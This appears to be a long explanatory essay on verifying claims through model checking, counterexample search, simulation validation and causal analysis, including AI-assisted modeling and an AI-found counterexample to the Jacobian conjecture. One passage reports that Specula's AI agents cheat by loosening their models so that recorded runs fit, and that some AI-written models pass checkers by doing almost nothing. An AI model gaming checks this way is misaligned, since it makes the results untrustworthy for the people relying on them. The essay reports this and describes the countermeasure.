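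In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe shows how the model checker FDR finds the attack. He modelled one Alice, one Bob and an intruder, Mallory, who could intercept messages, replay them and create new ones from anything he had learned. FDR returned a trace of eight events after which Bob accepts a session that Alice never started. Such checks typically took under two minutes. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice, who expects Mallory's name, rejects it.

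FDR found no attack on the repaired version, but it had examined only one run by each participant. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. Together, the search and the proof rule out attacks on larger systems too, assuming that the intruder cannot break the encryption or alter an encrypted message. Lowe's model also assumed that computers can always tell a name from a random number. Meadows dropped that assumption and, using her own tool, found another attack on the original protocol that FDR could not have found with Lowe's model.

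### Design errors at Amazon

Amazon's cloud division has used TLA+ since 2011, and six of its engineers described the results in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). The best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. Its designer had already written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs, and had tested the code heavily with simulated network failures. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and describing the design in it. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. Reviewers had missed this bug, and because the shortest path to it had 35 steps, a person would be very unlikely to think of it unaided.

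In another case, several reviews had missed a bug that was found only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning the language and describing the algorithm in it, and the checker then found the bug in seconds. It also found that the same problem could still arise in a different way after the team's proposed fix, but a stronger fix passed.

By the time of the article, Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The engineers who wrote it say they are sure they would not have found some of the bugs in any other way. They were promoting the method within the company and had no comparison group, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled study would be. But anyone with the model can confirm the bugs by following the steps that lead to them. Lamport's page *Industrial Use of TLA+* also quotes an encouraging report from Intel. In the areas that Intel's engineers had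 checked before detailed chip design, only one microarchitecture bug turned up in finished chips. They traced it to an unfounded assumption that one piece of logic would never interact with certain protocols.

The Amazon engineers also name two limits. They do not know whether the running code matches the design they checked. They also have no practical way to model a slowdown that keeps making itself worse, as when delayed customers retry their requests and add to the load.

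### Models written by AI

Writing a model of a real system used to take experts months. Language models can now produce one quickly, but it may not describe the system accurately. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on modeling 11 pieces of real software in TLA+. The language models did well on a simple lock, similar to the repaired one above. On Etcd Raft, which keeps copies of data consistent across machines, the best result matched only 15% of the code's recorded actions without error.

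When the team reran the test on newer models in 2026, the leading ones scored nearly 100% on syntax but still averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on the required properties, according to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*. They often reproduced a textbook version of the protocol. In ZooKeeper's election code, for example, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but a Claude model kept both, which allowed states that the real program never enters.

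A formal model can also pass a model checker because it does almost nothing. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models from 2025 could turn written descriptions of 100 systems into TLA+ models. The best language model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but its output passed the model checker only 16% of the time. Across the three strongest language models, 30 attempts passed. Nine of these never left their starting state and another nine checked only that variables held the right kind of value, so only 12 tested anything of substance.

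AI agents do much better when they can test a model against the running program. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) describes a system in which agents read the code, write the model, infer the properties and run the checker. The agents tend to cheat when a recorded run of the program doesn't fit their model. For example, they might let a server vote for any candidate, which makes every recorded election fit but also permits illegal ones. Specula therefore requires the model both to allow everything the program was seen to do and to obey the protocol's rules.

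Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. Model checking exposed 200 of the 249, and half of the shortest counterexamples had nine steps or fewer. The team had reported 89 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Specula's agents reproduce each violation in the real code, so a mistake in the model is unlikely to produce a false report. Finding no violations is weaker evidence that a system is correct, because the agents choose which scenarios to model and the search usually stops at a fixed depth or time limit.

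### Neural networks

A trained neural network is also a formal object, and engineers may want to know that no small change to a photograph can alter the label the network gives it. There are too many altered photographs to list, so verification tools work layer by layer, calculating a range that contains every value each neuron could take. Like the merged states of an abstraction, these ranges also include some values that can't occur, but they leave out none that can, so a property that holds for the ranges holds for the network. If the result is inconclusive, the tool splits a neuron's range into cases and tries again. With n neurons that each have two modes, there may be 2ⁿ cases.

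In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used the tool Reluplex to check 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 neurons. By 2022 an annual competition for such tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training). The properties to be checked involved changes to the image, ranging from a single altered pixel to small changes across the whole picture, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved some of them. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of what a tool can handle, because a large network may be easy to verify when only one pixel changes, while a much smaller one may be intractable for a wide range of inputs.

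Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The properties to verify in a language model are also much harder to specify. "The label stays the same" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to write one for "the answer is honest".

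## The case for searching for counterexamples

Many general claims cover too many cases for a model checker to visit and may have no known proof. People can still refute such a claim by finding one case in which it fails, as Popper argued. Finding that case may take decades, but readers can often confirm it in minutes, however it was found. The method therefore suits AI systems, whose guesses are often wrong, because a bad guess wastes only the time needed to check it.

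Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of mathematics who worked with Popper at the London School of Economics, added that a counterexample can show how to repair a claim. He made this argument in *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964.

### Refutation and repair

Lakatos's main example concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

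Augustin-Louis Cauchy later gave a proof. If the surface were made of rubber, we could remove one face and stretch the rest flat on a table, and the total should then be 1. Drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle leaves the total unchanged, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Removing the triangles one at a time, working inwards from the outside, doesn't change the total either, because each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and restoring the missing face makes 2.

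A picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 0, not 2 as Euler's formula requires. One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to say that a picture frame is not a "real" polyhedron. This saves the formula by changing the meaning of a word, and nobody learns anything from it. A more careful response is to limit the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The limited claim is true, but it leaves out many dented solids that obey the formula, and it does not explain why the formula fails for the frame.

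Lakatos preferred to find the step where the proof fails. A picture frame with one face removed cannot be stretched flat, because of the hole through the middle. The repaired claim therefore covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This condition is less arbitrary than a ban on frames, because the proof depends on it.

The repaired claim has a counterexample too. When a small cube is glued to the middle of a larger cube's top face, the total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This surface can be stretched flat, but the face around the small cube is a ring. A line from the inner edge of a ring to its outer edge does not cut it in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face. The claim needs a second condition, that no face has a hole. Mathematicians eventually found a broader formula, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, for solids with g tunnels, no ring-shaped faces and no internal cavities.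 A frame has one tunnel, so its total is 0.

### Ways of searching

Programmers can automate the search by stating a property and letting a computer try random cases. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised this approach, called property-based testing, with QuickCheck, a tool they published in 2000. Suppose a programmer believes that joining two lists and reversing the result is the same as reversing each list and then joining them. QuickCheck generates pairs of random lists and compares the two results. It soon finds a failure, such as [7, 2] and [5, 9, 4], which give [4, 9, 5, 2, 7] when joined first and [2, 7, 4, 9, 5] when reversed first.

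The tool then *shrinks* the failing case. It deletes elements or tries smaller numbers, and keeps each change only if the property still fails. It might finish with [0] and [1], for which the two sides of the property give [1, 0] and [0, 1]. This case is small enough for the programmer to see that the reversed second list has to come first. The programmer corrects the property and runs the tests again, and any new failure requires another revision.

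*Fuzzing* usually tests only whether a program crashes, so nobody has to write a detailed property. In 1990 Barton Miller and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters had crashed between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tried. Random input rarely gets past a program's first checks, so modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches new code, alter it slightly and try again. In 2014 Michał Zalewski ran his fuzzer AFL on a program that reads JPEG images, starting from a file that contained only the word "hello". AFL eventually produced valid JPEG files without a description of the format.

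Random testing can miss a rare failure. For example, a programmer may assume that the absolute value of a standard 32-bit Java integer is never negative. This is false for one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, −2,147,483,648, because the largest positive integer is 2,147,483,647 and the result wraps round to the same negative number. A constraint solver, which works like the SAT solvers in bounded model checking but also handles arithmetic, finds this input almost at once from the formula |x| < 0. When a solver establishes that no input satisfies a formula like this, it has proved the programmer's claim for every case the formula covers. Solvers can take impractically long on large formulas or difficult arithmetic.

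Another kind of search uses a score for how close each candidate comes to breaking the claim. In 2021 Adam Zsolt Wagner applied this to conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One of them says that every connected graph with n points, for n of at least 3, satisfies

λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which points are joined by a line, and μ is the largest number of lines you can pick with no two sharing an endpoint. Wagner had a neural network generate many graphs with 19 points, trained it on those with the lowest λ + μ, and repeated this until a graph broke the bound.

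A simple graph of that size refutes the conjecture. It has two hubs, each joined to eight outer points, and one extra point joined to both hubs. Then μ = 2 and λ = √10, so the left side is about 5.16 and the right side about 5.24. With seven outer points per hub, both sides are exactly 5. Anyone who tried only the smaller graphs of this shape would have found no counterexample.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run a similar search over computer programs. A language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores what they produce, and the model builds on the best programs in the next round. Ding and colleagues consider such systems more trustworthy than those that judge their own output. The evaluator may still contain a mistake that the search exploits, so the highest-scoring result needs a separate check.

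### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of space by formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point, and is zero where the map flattens space. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one.

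A reversible map never sends two points to the same place, so a polynomial map that does, and has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant, would refute the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a forum user who said in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could simply write down such a map. Mathematicians were divided on whether one existed, according to John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026).

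On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later, posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* gives its length as 216 characters. The map sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

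The algebra becomes much shorter with two substitutions that Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, uses to explain the map. Let u = 1 + xy and g = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Wherever x is not zero,

f₁ = (u + u² − gu³)/x²

f₂ = (2 + 4u − 3gu²)/x

f₃ = gx

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2 and g is 0. Therefore f₁ = −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4, f₂ = 2 − 2 = 0 and f₃ = 0, so the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), u and g have the same values, so the image is the same. In the original formulas, every term except z vanishes when x and y are zero, so (0, 0, −1/4) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). Since three different points have the same image, the map has no inverse.

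The map's determinant is the product of the determinants of two successive steps. The step from (x, y, z) to (x, u, g) has determinant −x³. The step from (x, u, g) to (f₁, f₂, f₃) has determinant 2/x³, because all the terms containing u or g cancel. Their product is −2. The determinant is also −2 where x is zero, because it is a polynomial and therefore continuous.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked both facts in the proof assistant Isabelle within two days of the announcement. They also proved that adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension.

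Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, shows how a person might have found it. He noticed that f₃ factors into x and 2 − 3xy − x²z, which no component of a reversible polynomial map can do. So he started with a similar component, x + x²y + x³z, and assumed that the other two contained z only to the first power. He wrote the determinant as a polynomial in z and chose the simplest expressions that made the z² and z terms vanish and left a constant. The result is Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled. Every step is elementary, but van den Essen already knew from Alpöge's map what kind of component to start with.

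### What a counterexample teaches

In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg calls the result a significant achievement for AI but says the counterexample itself "tells us essentially nothing". In his view, it shows only that there are a great many polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people can.

Mathematicians learned a lot from the formula within days, though the formula alone explains very little. A mathematician named Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, and David Speyer found a geometric explanation on 23 July. Gao describes the map as built from the tangent lines of a plane curve. Three of these lines pass through a typical point of the plane, so a map that sends each position on each tangent line to a point of the plane is usually three-to-one. Its determinant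 is zero on the curve itself, where two of the tangents merge. Alpöge's map adds a third variable that exactly cancels this zero, and the points that would have merged go to infinity instead.

This explanation suggests the kind of repair Lakatos wanted. Mathematicians already knew the conjecture holds for *proper* maps, where points that go to infinity always have images that also go to infinity. The counterexample shows why that condition matters.

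The original conjecture was always false in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The map x + x² has derivative 1 + 2x = 1, yet it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. Adjamagbo proposed a different repair, which excludes this case by requiring that the number of points sharing a typical image is not a multiple of 2. Huq-Kuruvilla (2026), in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture*, refuted that version too by modifying Alpöge's map to produce one with determinant 1 and three points for each typical image.

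The Hirsch conjecture went through two such rounds. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that on a polyhedron in d dimensions with n faces, any corner can be reached from any other along at most n − d edges. For a cube, that is 6 − 3 = 3. *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?* (2012) credits Victor Klee and David Walkup with the first counterexample, in 1967. Their polyhedron extends to infinity, so mathematicians restricted the conjecture to bounded polyhedra. Francisco Santos refuted that version in 2010, and a later counterexample with 40 faces in 20 dimensions has two corners 21 edges apart, one more than the conjecture allows. This left the weaker claim that some polynomial in n and d limits the distance.

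### Counterexamples found by people and by AI

Some commentators see finding counterexamples as one of AI's main strengths. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) divides most of AI's recent advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

The available counts don't suggest that AI relies on counterexamples more than people do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. These counts probably overlap, and they don't measure how often AI succeeds when it looks for a counterexample. A model can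 find one only if the conjecture is false, and nobody knows how many of the remaining conjectures are false.

Some counterexamples are also much harder to check than others. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as the number of points in the plane increases. No single arrangement could refute a claim about growth, so OpenAI's model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove that they contain enough pairs to exceed the limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the construction and wrote it up, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week of OpenAI publishing the result in May 2026, researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

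A genuine counterexample may refute only a careless wording. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for his online list. Correcting a statement in this way is legitimate if the author plainly meant something else, but rewording it only to exclude the counterexample is monster-barring.

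### When the search finds nothing

Finding no counterexample is much weaker evidence than finding one. If a property fails in a share p of cases, the probability that n cases drawn independently at random all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 such cases all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

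Passing 3,000 random tests may be good enough for a program that can tolerate an occasional error, but it is weak evidence for a universal claim, which a single counterexample makes false. If a claim fails in one case in a million, 3,000 random tests will miss the failure, and so accept the false claim, 99.7% of the time.

The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If a programmer tests a sorting routine on 3,000 random short lists, the bound does not cover long lists or lists that an attacker designs to break the routine.

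Pólya's conjecture is a famous example of how testing only small cases can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, for every n of at least 2, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The claim first fails at n = 906,150,257, so somebody checking each n in order from 2 would have seen more than 900 million successes in a row. The rule of three doesn't apply to those tests, because they are not a random sample of all numbers. The claim fails for most of the next 338,000 or so values of n, so 10,000 random choices below a billion would probably have included a failure, but nobody could have known in advance that a billion was high enough.

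Small cases also misled Euler. In 1782 he considered n regiments that each send one officer of each of n ranks. He conjectured that when n is 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, the officers cannot be arranged in a square so that each row and column contains every regiment and every rank exactly once. He was right about 2 and 6 but wrong about all the others. According to The Indian Express, his conjecture stood for nearly 180 years before R. C. Bose, S. S. Shrikhande and E. T. Parker disproved it.

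An AI system can widen a search for counterexamples by suggesting more tests, but the extra tests do not make the search exhaustive, as a model checker's search can be. Formal Philosophy's *Resolution, refutation, and falsification* (2026) points out that someone still has to show that the tests leave nothing out.

Even a proof that covers many cases can be a poor guide to the others. T. T. Moh had verified the Jacobian conjecture for all maps in two variables of degree up to 100, where the degree is the largest total power in any term. Alpöge's counterexample has degree 7 but uses three variables. The two-variable conjecture is still open.

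## The case for simulation

Nobody can rerun several centuries of forest growth, or wait ten thousand years to see whether buried nuclear waste leaks. Modellers argue that people can still test theories about such processes by simulating them and comparing the results with observations.

Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* gives an example from ecology. Beech forest once covered much of central Europe, broken up by patches of other species and younger trees. To explain the patches, the ecologist Christian Wissel divided a simulated forest into squares that cycle from open ground to birch, mixed forest, mature beech and back to open ground. With these rules alone, a forest that started out random stayed random. It became patchy after Wissel added the observed fact that when an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north often dies too, because beech trunks cannot tolerate strong sun.

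A later model called BEFORE added the height of the trees and the effect of storms. It also produced patches, which its designers had not written into the rules. This is evidence that the processes in each model are enough to cause patches. It cannot show which process matters more in real forests, because both models produce patches.

A comparison with observation can also count against a theory. Weisberg describes a simulation of nomadic herdsmen in north Cameroon, who negotiate with farmers for pasture. In one version the herdsmen considered only the cost, while in another they remembered which farmers had agreed or refused before. Only the version with memory reproduced the contacts that real herdsmen keep up across many villages.

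### Are the equations solved correctly?

Before comparing a simulation with the world, modellers need to know that the program solves its equations accurately. Most physical theories use continuous equations, which a computer approximates by dividing space and time into small cells. In a grid-refinement study, modellers repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller cells. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* explains that the error should shrink towards zero, apart from rounding.

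Suppose water flows through a channel one metre wide, and its speed at a distance x from one wall is 6x(1 − x) metres per second. A program calculates the total flow per metre of depth. It cuts the channel into strips, averages the speeds at the two edges of each strip, multiplies each average by the strip's width and adds up the results.

| Strips | Width of each (m) | Computed flow (m²/s) | Change |
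|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.960 | |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.0075 |

The second change is a quarter of the first. If the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the width of a strip, then halving h divides the error by 2ᵖ. The formula that MDO Lab, an aerospace research group, gives for the observed order p is

p = ln(0.030 / 0.0075) / ln 2 = 2

so the method is second-order. Let e be the error that remains with 20 strips. The error with 10 strips was then 4e, and the difference between the two, 3e, is 0.0075. That makes e = 0.0025 and the limit 1.000. Calculus gives the same answer here, but modellers mostly need this technique, called Richardson extrapolation, for equations that nobody can solve exactly.

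The extrapolation is accurate only if the grids are already fine enough (Phillips and Roy, 2014). One way to check is to run a fourth grid, with 40 strips, which should give about 0.9994. If the changes had only halved each time, a method designed to be second-order would be behaving like a first-order one, which often means the code contains a mistake.

Refining the grid does not reveal that a program is accurately solving the wrong equation. If the programmer had typed 5x(1 − x) by mistake, the results would have converged just as smoothly to 0.833. Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* (2019), describe a remedy called the method of manufactured solutions. The programmer chooses an answer and then alters the equation so that this answer solves it. For example, the equation for heat spreading along a rod is ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x². The function u = t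 sin x solves it once (1 + t) sin x is added to the right-hand side. The programmer adds that term to the code and checks that the program returns t sin x.

### Are they the right equations?

A model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any data used to tune it. Modellers therefore fit the model to only part of the data and check how well it predicts the rest.

This works only if they don't adjust the model afterwards. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how hydrologists divided their data in this way and called the second comparison "verification". The match was usually poor, so the hydrologists adjusted the model again. The held-out data had then become part of the fitting, so agreement with them no longer tested the model.

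Statisticians can also use a *posterior predictive check* to test a model they have fitted to data. They simulate many new data sets from the fitted model and ask whether the real one looks out of place among them. "Posterior" refers to the range of values that remain plausible for the model's unknown numbers after fitting.

Suppose a clinic saw 400 patients in 100 days, and a statistician assumes that patients arrive independently and at the same average rate every day. The plausible averages run from about 3.6 to 4.4 patients a day. The statistician picks one at random from the posterior, simulates 100 days, counts the days without patients, and repeats this a thousand times. The simulated records typically have about two empty days. The real record has 14 because the clinic closes on Sundays, which the model leaves out. Comparing the average number of patients per day would not have exposed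 the problem, because the model was fitted to match that average.

The check is lenient because the model is tested on the same data it was fitted to. It also covers only the features somebody thinks to compare.

### Fifty years of climate projections

A forecast cannot be tuned to match the outcome, because the data do not exist yet. Climate scientists more often test their models against past data, which they may have had in mind when adjusting uncertain parts of the models. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore compared 17 past projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020).

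Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, four were too high and three were too low. But a projection depends on a guess about future emissions as well as on physics, and climate scientists cannot be expected to foresee economic growth. The team therefore also compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent. In the best-known case, the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 overestimated the warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases.

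Correcting a forecast afterwards can excuse its errors, but the team applied the same correction to every projection, and it turned one apparent success, from 1970, into a failure. "Consistent" is a weak standard because many projections are compatible with a short, noisy record. The team's skill score is more informative. It equals 1 for a perfect projection and falls below 0 for one that does worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 with or without the correction.

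Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

The models' record is more mixed in recent data. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* puts the observed warming from 1984 to 2025 at 0.23 °C per decade, against 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 °C in Hansen's three scenarios. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, which Hausfather wrote in December 2025, compares three later generations of models. The average of the models from around 2004 matches the trend since 1970 almost exactly, while the average of those from around 2020 warms about 23% too fast. Over the past 15 years,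 however, the world has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade, which is faster than in the older models. Hausfather thinks natural swings such as El Niño probably account for some of this.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave some of the newest climate models less weight because they predicted unusually high warming. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, argue that grading models against observed warming was biased. They estimate that natural variability had held down the observed warming in recent decades. According to Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, this effect was strongest from 1981 to 2014, the period earlier studies had used to grade the models.

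The team removed an estimate of this variability and added satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. Their range for the *transient climate response*, the warming by the time carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled, is 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 °C. Gyuleva told Aris that the result needs more evidence from other sources, and the climate scientist Drew Shindell is not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good standard for comparison. If the team is right, an accurate model can fail to match real data, because the observed climate is only one of many that natural variability could have produced.

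### Two objections

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean establishing that a claim is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock in every cell, and cells may be kilometres across. Geologists measure this at a limited number of places, usually on a much smaller scale. If the model disagrees with the data, any of its assumptions may be at fault. If it agrees, a different model might also have agreed, or two errors may have cancelled, as they did in the 1970s climate projections.

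Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis in their sense, and that a model gains support as it matches more observations of more kinds. Most modellers could agree with that, but the word "verified" mattered because governments were using models to judge whether sites such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. A small error in such a model might have no visible effect over the decades for which data exist, but a large effect over the life of the site.

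Their point about tuning is harder to answer. If modellers adjust a model until it fits the data, it will match them whether or not its physics is right, so checking it against those data has a high false acceptance rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), the philosopher Wendy Parker says modellers too often just compare output with observations, when they should ask how likely the match would have been if the hypothesis were false. Using more kinds of observation helps, because errors that cancel in one are less likely to cancel in all of them. *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (Hassler, 2026) reviews how climate scientists now do this.

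The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that modellers cannot in practice separate whether they solved the equations correctly from whether the equations are right. Mathematicians can rarely prove that a program's output is close to the exact solution of complicated nonlinear equations, so modellers judge the equations and the solution method together, by whether the results look right. They sometimes choose equations whose errors offset those introduced by the grid. When such a simulation matches the data, nobody can tell how much of the match is due to the theory.

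Margaret Morrison replied that Winsberg exaggerates, because engineers have systematic ways of estimating numerical errors. Jebeile and Ardourel explain the mathematics. A numerical method is *consistent* if the error in a single step vanishes as the steps shrink, and *stable* if its results stay within fixed bounds. A theorem named after Peter Lax guarantees that certain methods of solving linear equations converge to the exact solution if they are consistent and stable, so their convergence can be established without observations.

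For nonlinear equations, Jebeile and Ardourel point to formal methods such as model checking. Their main example is ADCIRC, a program that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study flooding from hurricanes. It divides the coast into a mesh of triangles, more than a million of them in one case. John Baugh and Alper Altuntas used a tool called Alloy to check properties of such a mesh, including the rule for when a dry triangle becomes wet. In one check, Alloy established in less than a minute that no counterexample existed up to a chosen size.

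That shows modellers can do part of the work without looking at any floods. It does not answer Winsberg's main point, because a well-formed mesh and a correct rule for wetting do not guarantee that the computed water levels are close to the exact solution. Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that the answer depends on the field. They accept Winsberg's account of climate science but not of safety-critical engineering, where formal methods are more common. Winsberg has since conceded something similar about simulations of the US nuclear stockpile.

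### Simulators that learn from data

Some newer simulators are neural networks that learn from examples how a system tends to behave, instead of starting from a theory's equations. There may then be no equations whose solution can be checked, so nearly all the evidence has to come from held-out data. A good score on those data means little until somebody has tried a much simpler method on them.

Learned simulators have done best at forecasting the weather, where decades of detailed data exist. They have more trouble with conditions outside that data. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several learned weather models with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The physics-based model was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and the learned models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. RealClimate's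 *AI/ML climate magic?* (2026) raises the same concern about using machine learning to turn global climate projections into local ones, since the training data come from a cooler world.

The choice of test can also decide which method looks better. Björn Lütjens and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of climate emulators, which imitate slower physical models, to compare a simple linear regression with ClimaX, a neural network with about 100 million parameters. The regression did better on three of the four variables, including rainfall. But the test data contained a lot of natural variability. When the team averaged over many more simulations to remove it, a neural network beat the regression on rainfall, although the regression was still better on temperature.

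Biologists hope that "virtual cells" will predict the effects of switching genes on or off, which would save many laboratory experiments. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models on data from leukaemia cells in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 genes in pairs. They compared the models with a simple rule that adds up the changes each gene in a pair causes alone. All seven models had larger errors than this rule, even though they had trained on half of the pairs and the rule had used none. Biologists most need a simulator for pairs whose combined effect differs from this sum, which the rule cannot predict by construction. The models were no better at finding those pairs than a baseline that assumed nothing changes.

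Henry Miller and colleagues replied later that year that common measures of error are badly calibrated, because many genetic changes have small effects, so predicting the average response scores well. On measures they had calibrated, learned models did beat such uninformative baselines. This is easier than beating a good simple rule, but it suggests that some of the earlier failures came from the scoring.

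Researchers have also used language models to stand in for survey respondents. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to a standard social survey matched each person's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. When the model had only demographic facts such as age and sex, the figure was 71%.

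A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University built "digital twins" of survey participants from extensive data about each person, then compared them with the real participants in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, and the extra personal data barely improved predictions of the population's average answer.

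A simulated respondent can have high accuracy and low correlation at once. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a program that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time, but it cannot identify anyone who would say no.

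## The case for causal analysis

A simulator can predict an outcome accurately without showing what causes it. The number of fire engines at a fire predicts the damage well, but sending fewer engines would not reduce it. To find out what would happen if people acted differently, researchers would ideally run an experiment and assign the treatment at random. Often they can't, because it would be unethical, too slow or too expensive.

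The statistician Donald Rubin, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argue that researchers can answer many causal questions from ordinary records if they state their assumptions about what causes what. Critics can then dispute a particular assumption instead of the whole conclusion. The assumptions also show which questions researchers cannot answer from such records, however many they collect.

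### Potential outcomes and causal diagrams

Rubin's framework gives each person two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is the person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, so the treatment's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. Researchers therefore compare groups, which is misleading if the groups would have fared differently even without the treatment.

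The usual problem is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and its supposed effect. If doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug may look harmful even when it works, because severity affects both who gets the drug and who dies.

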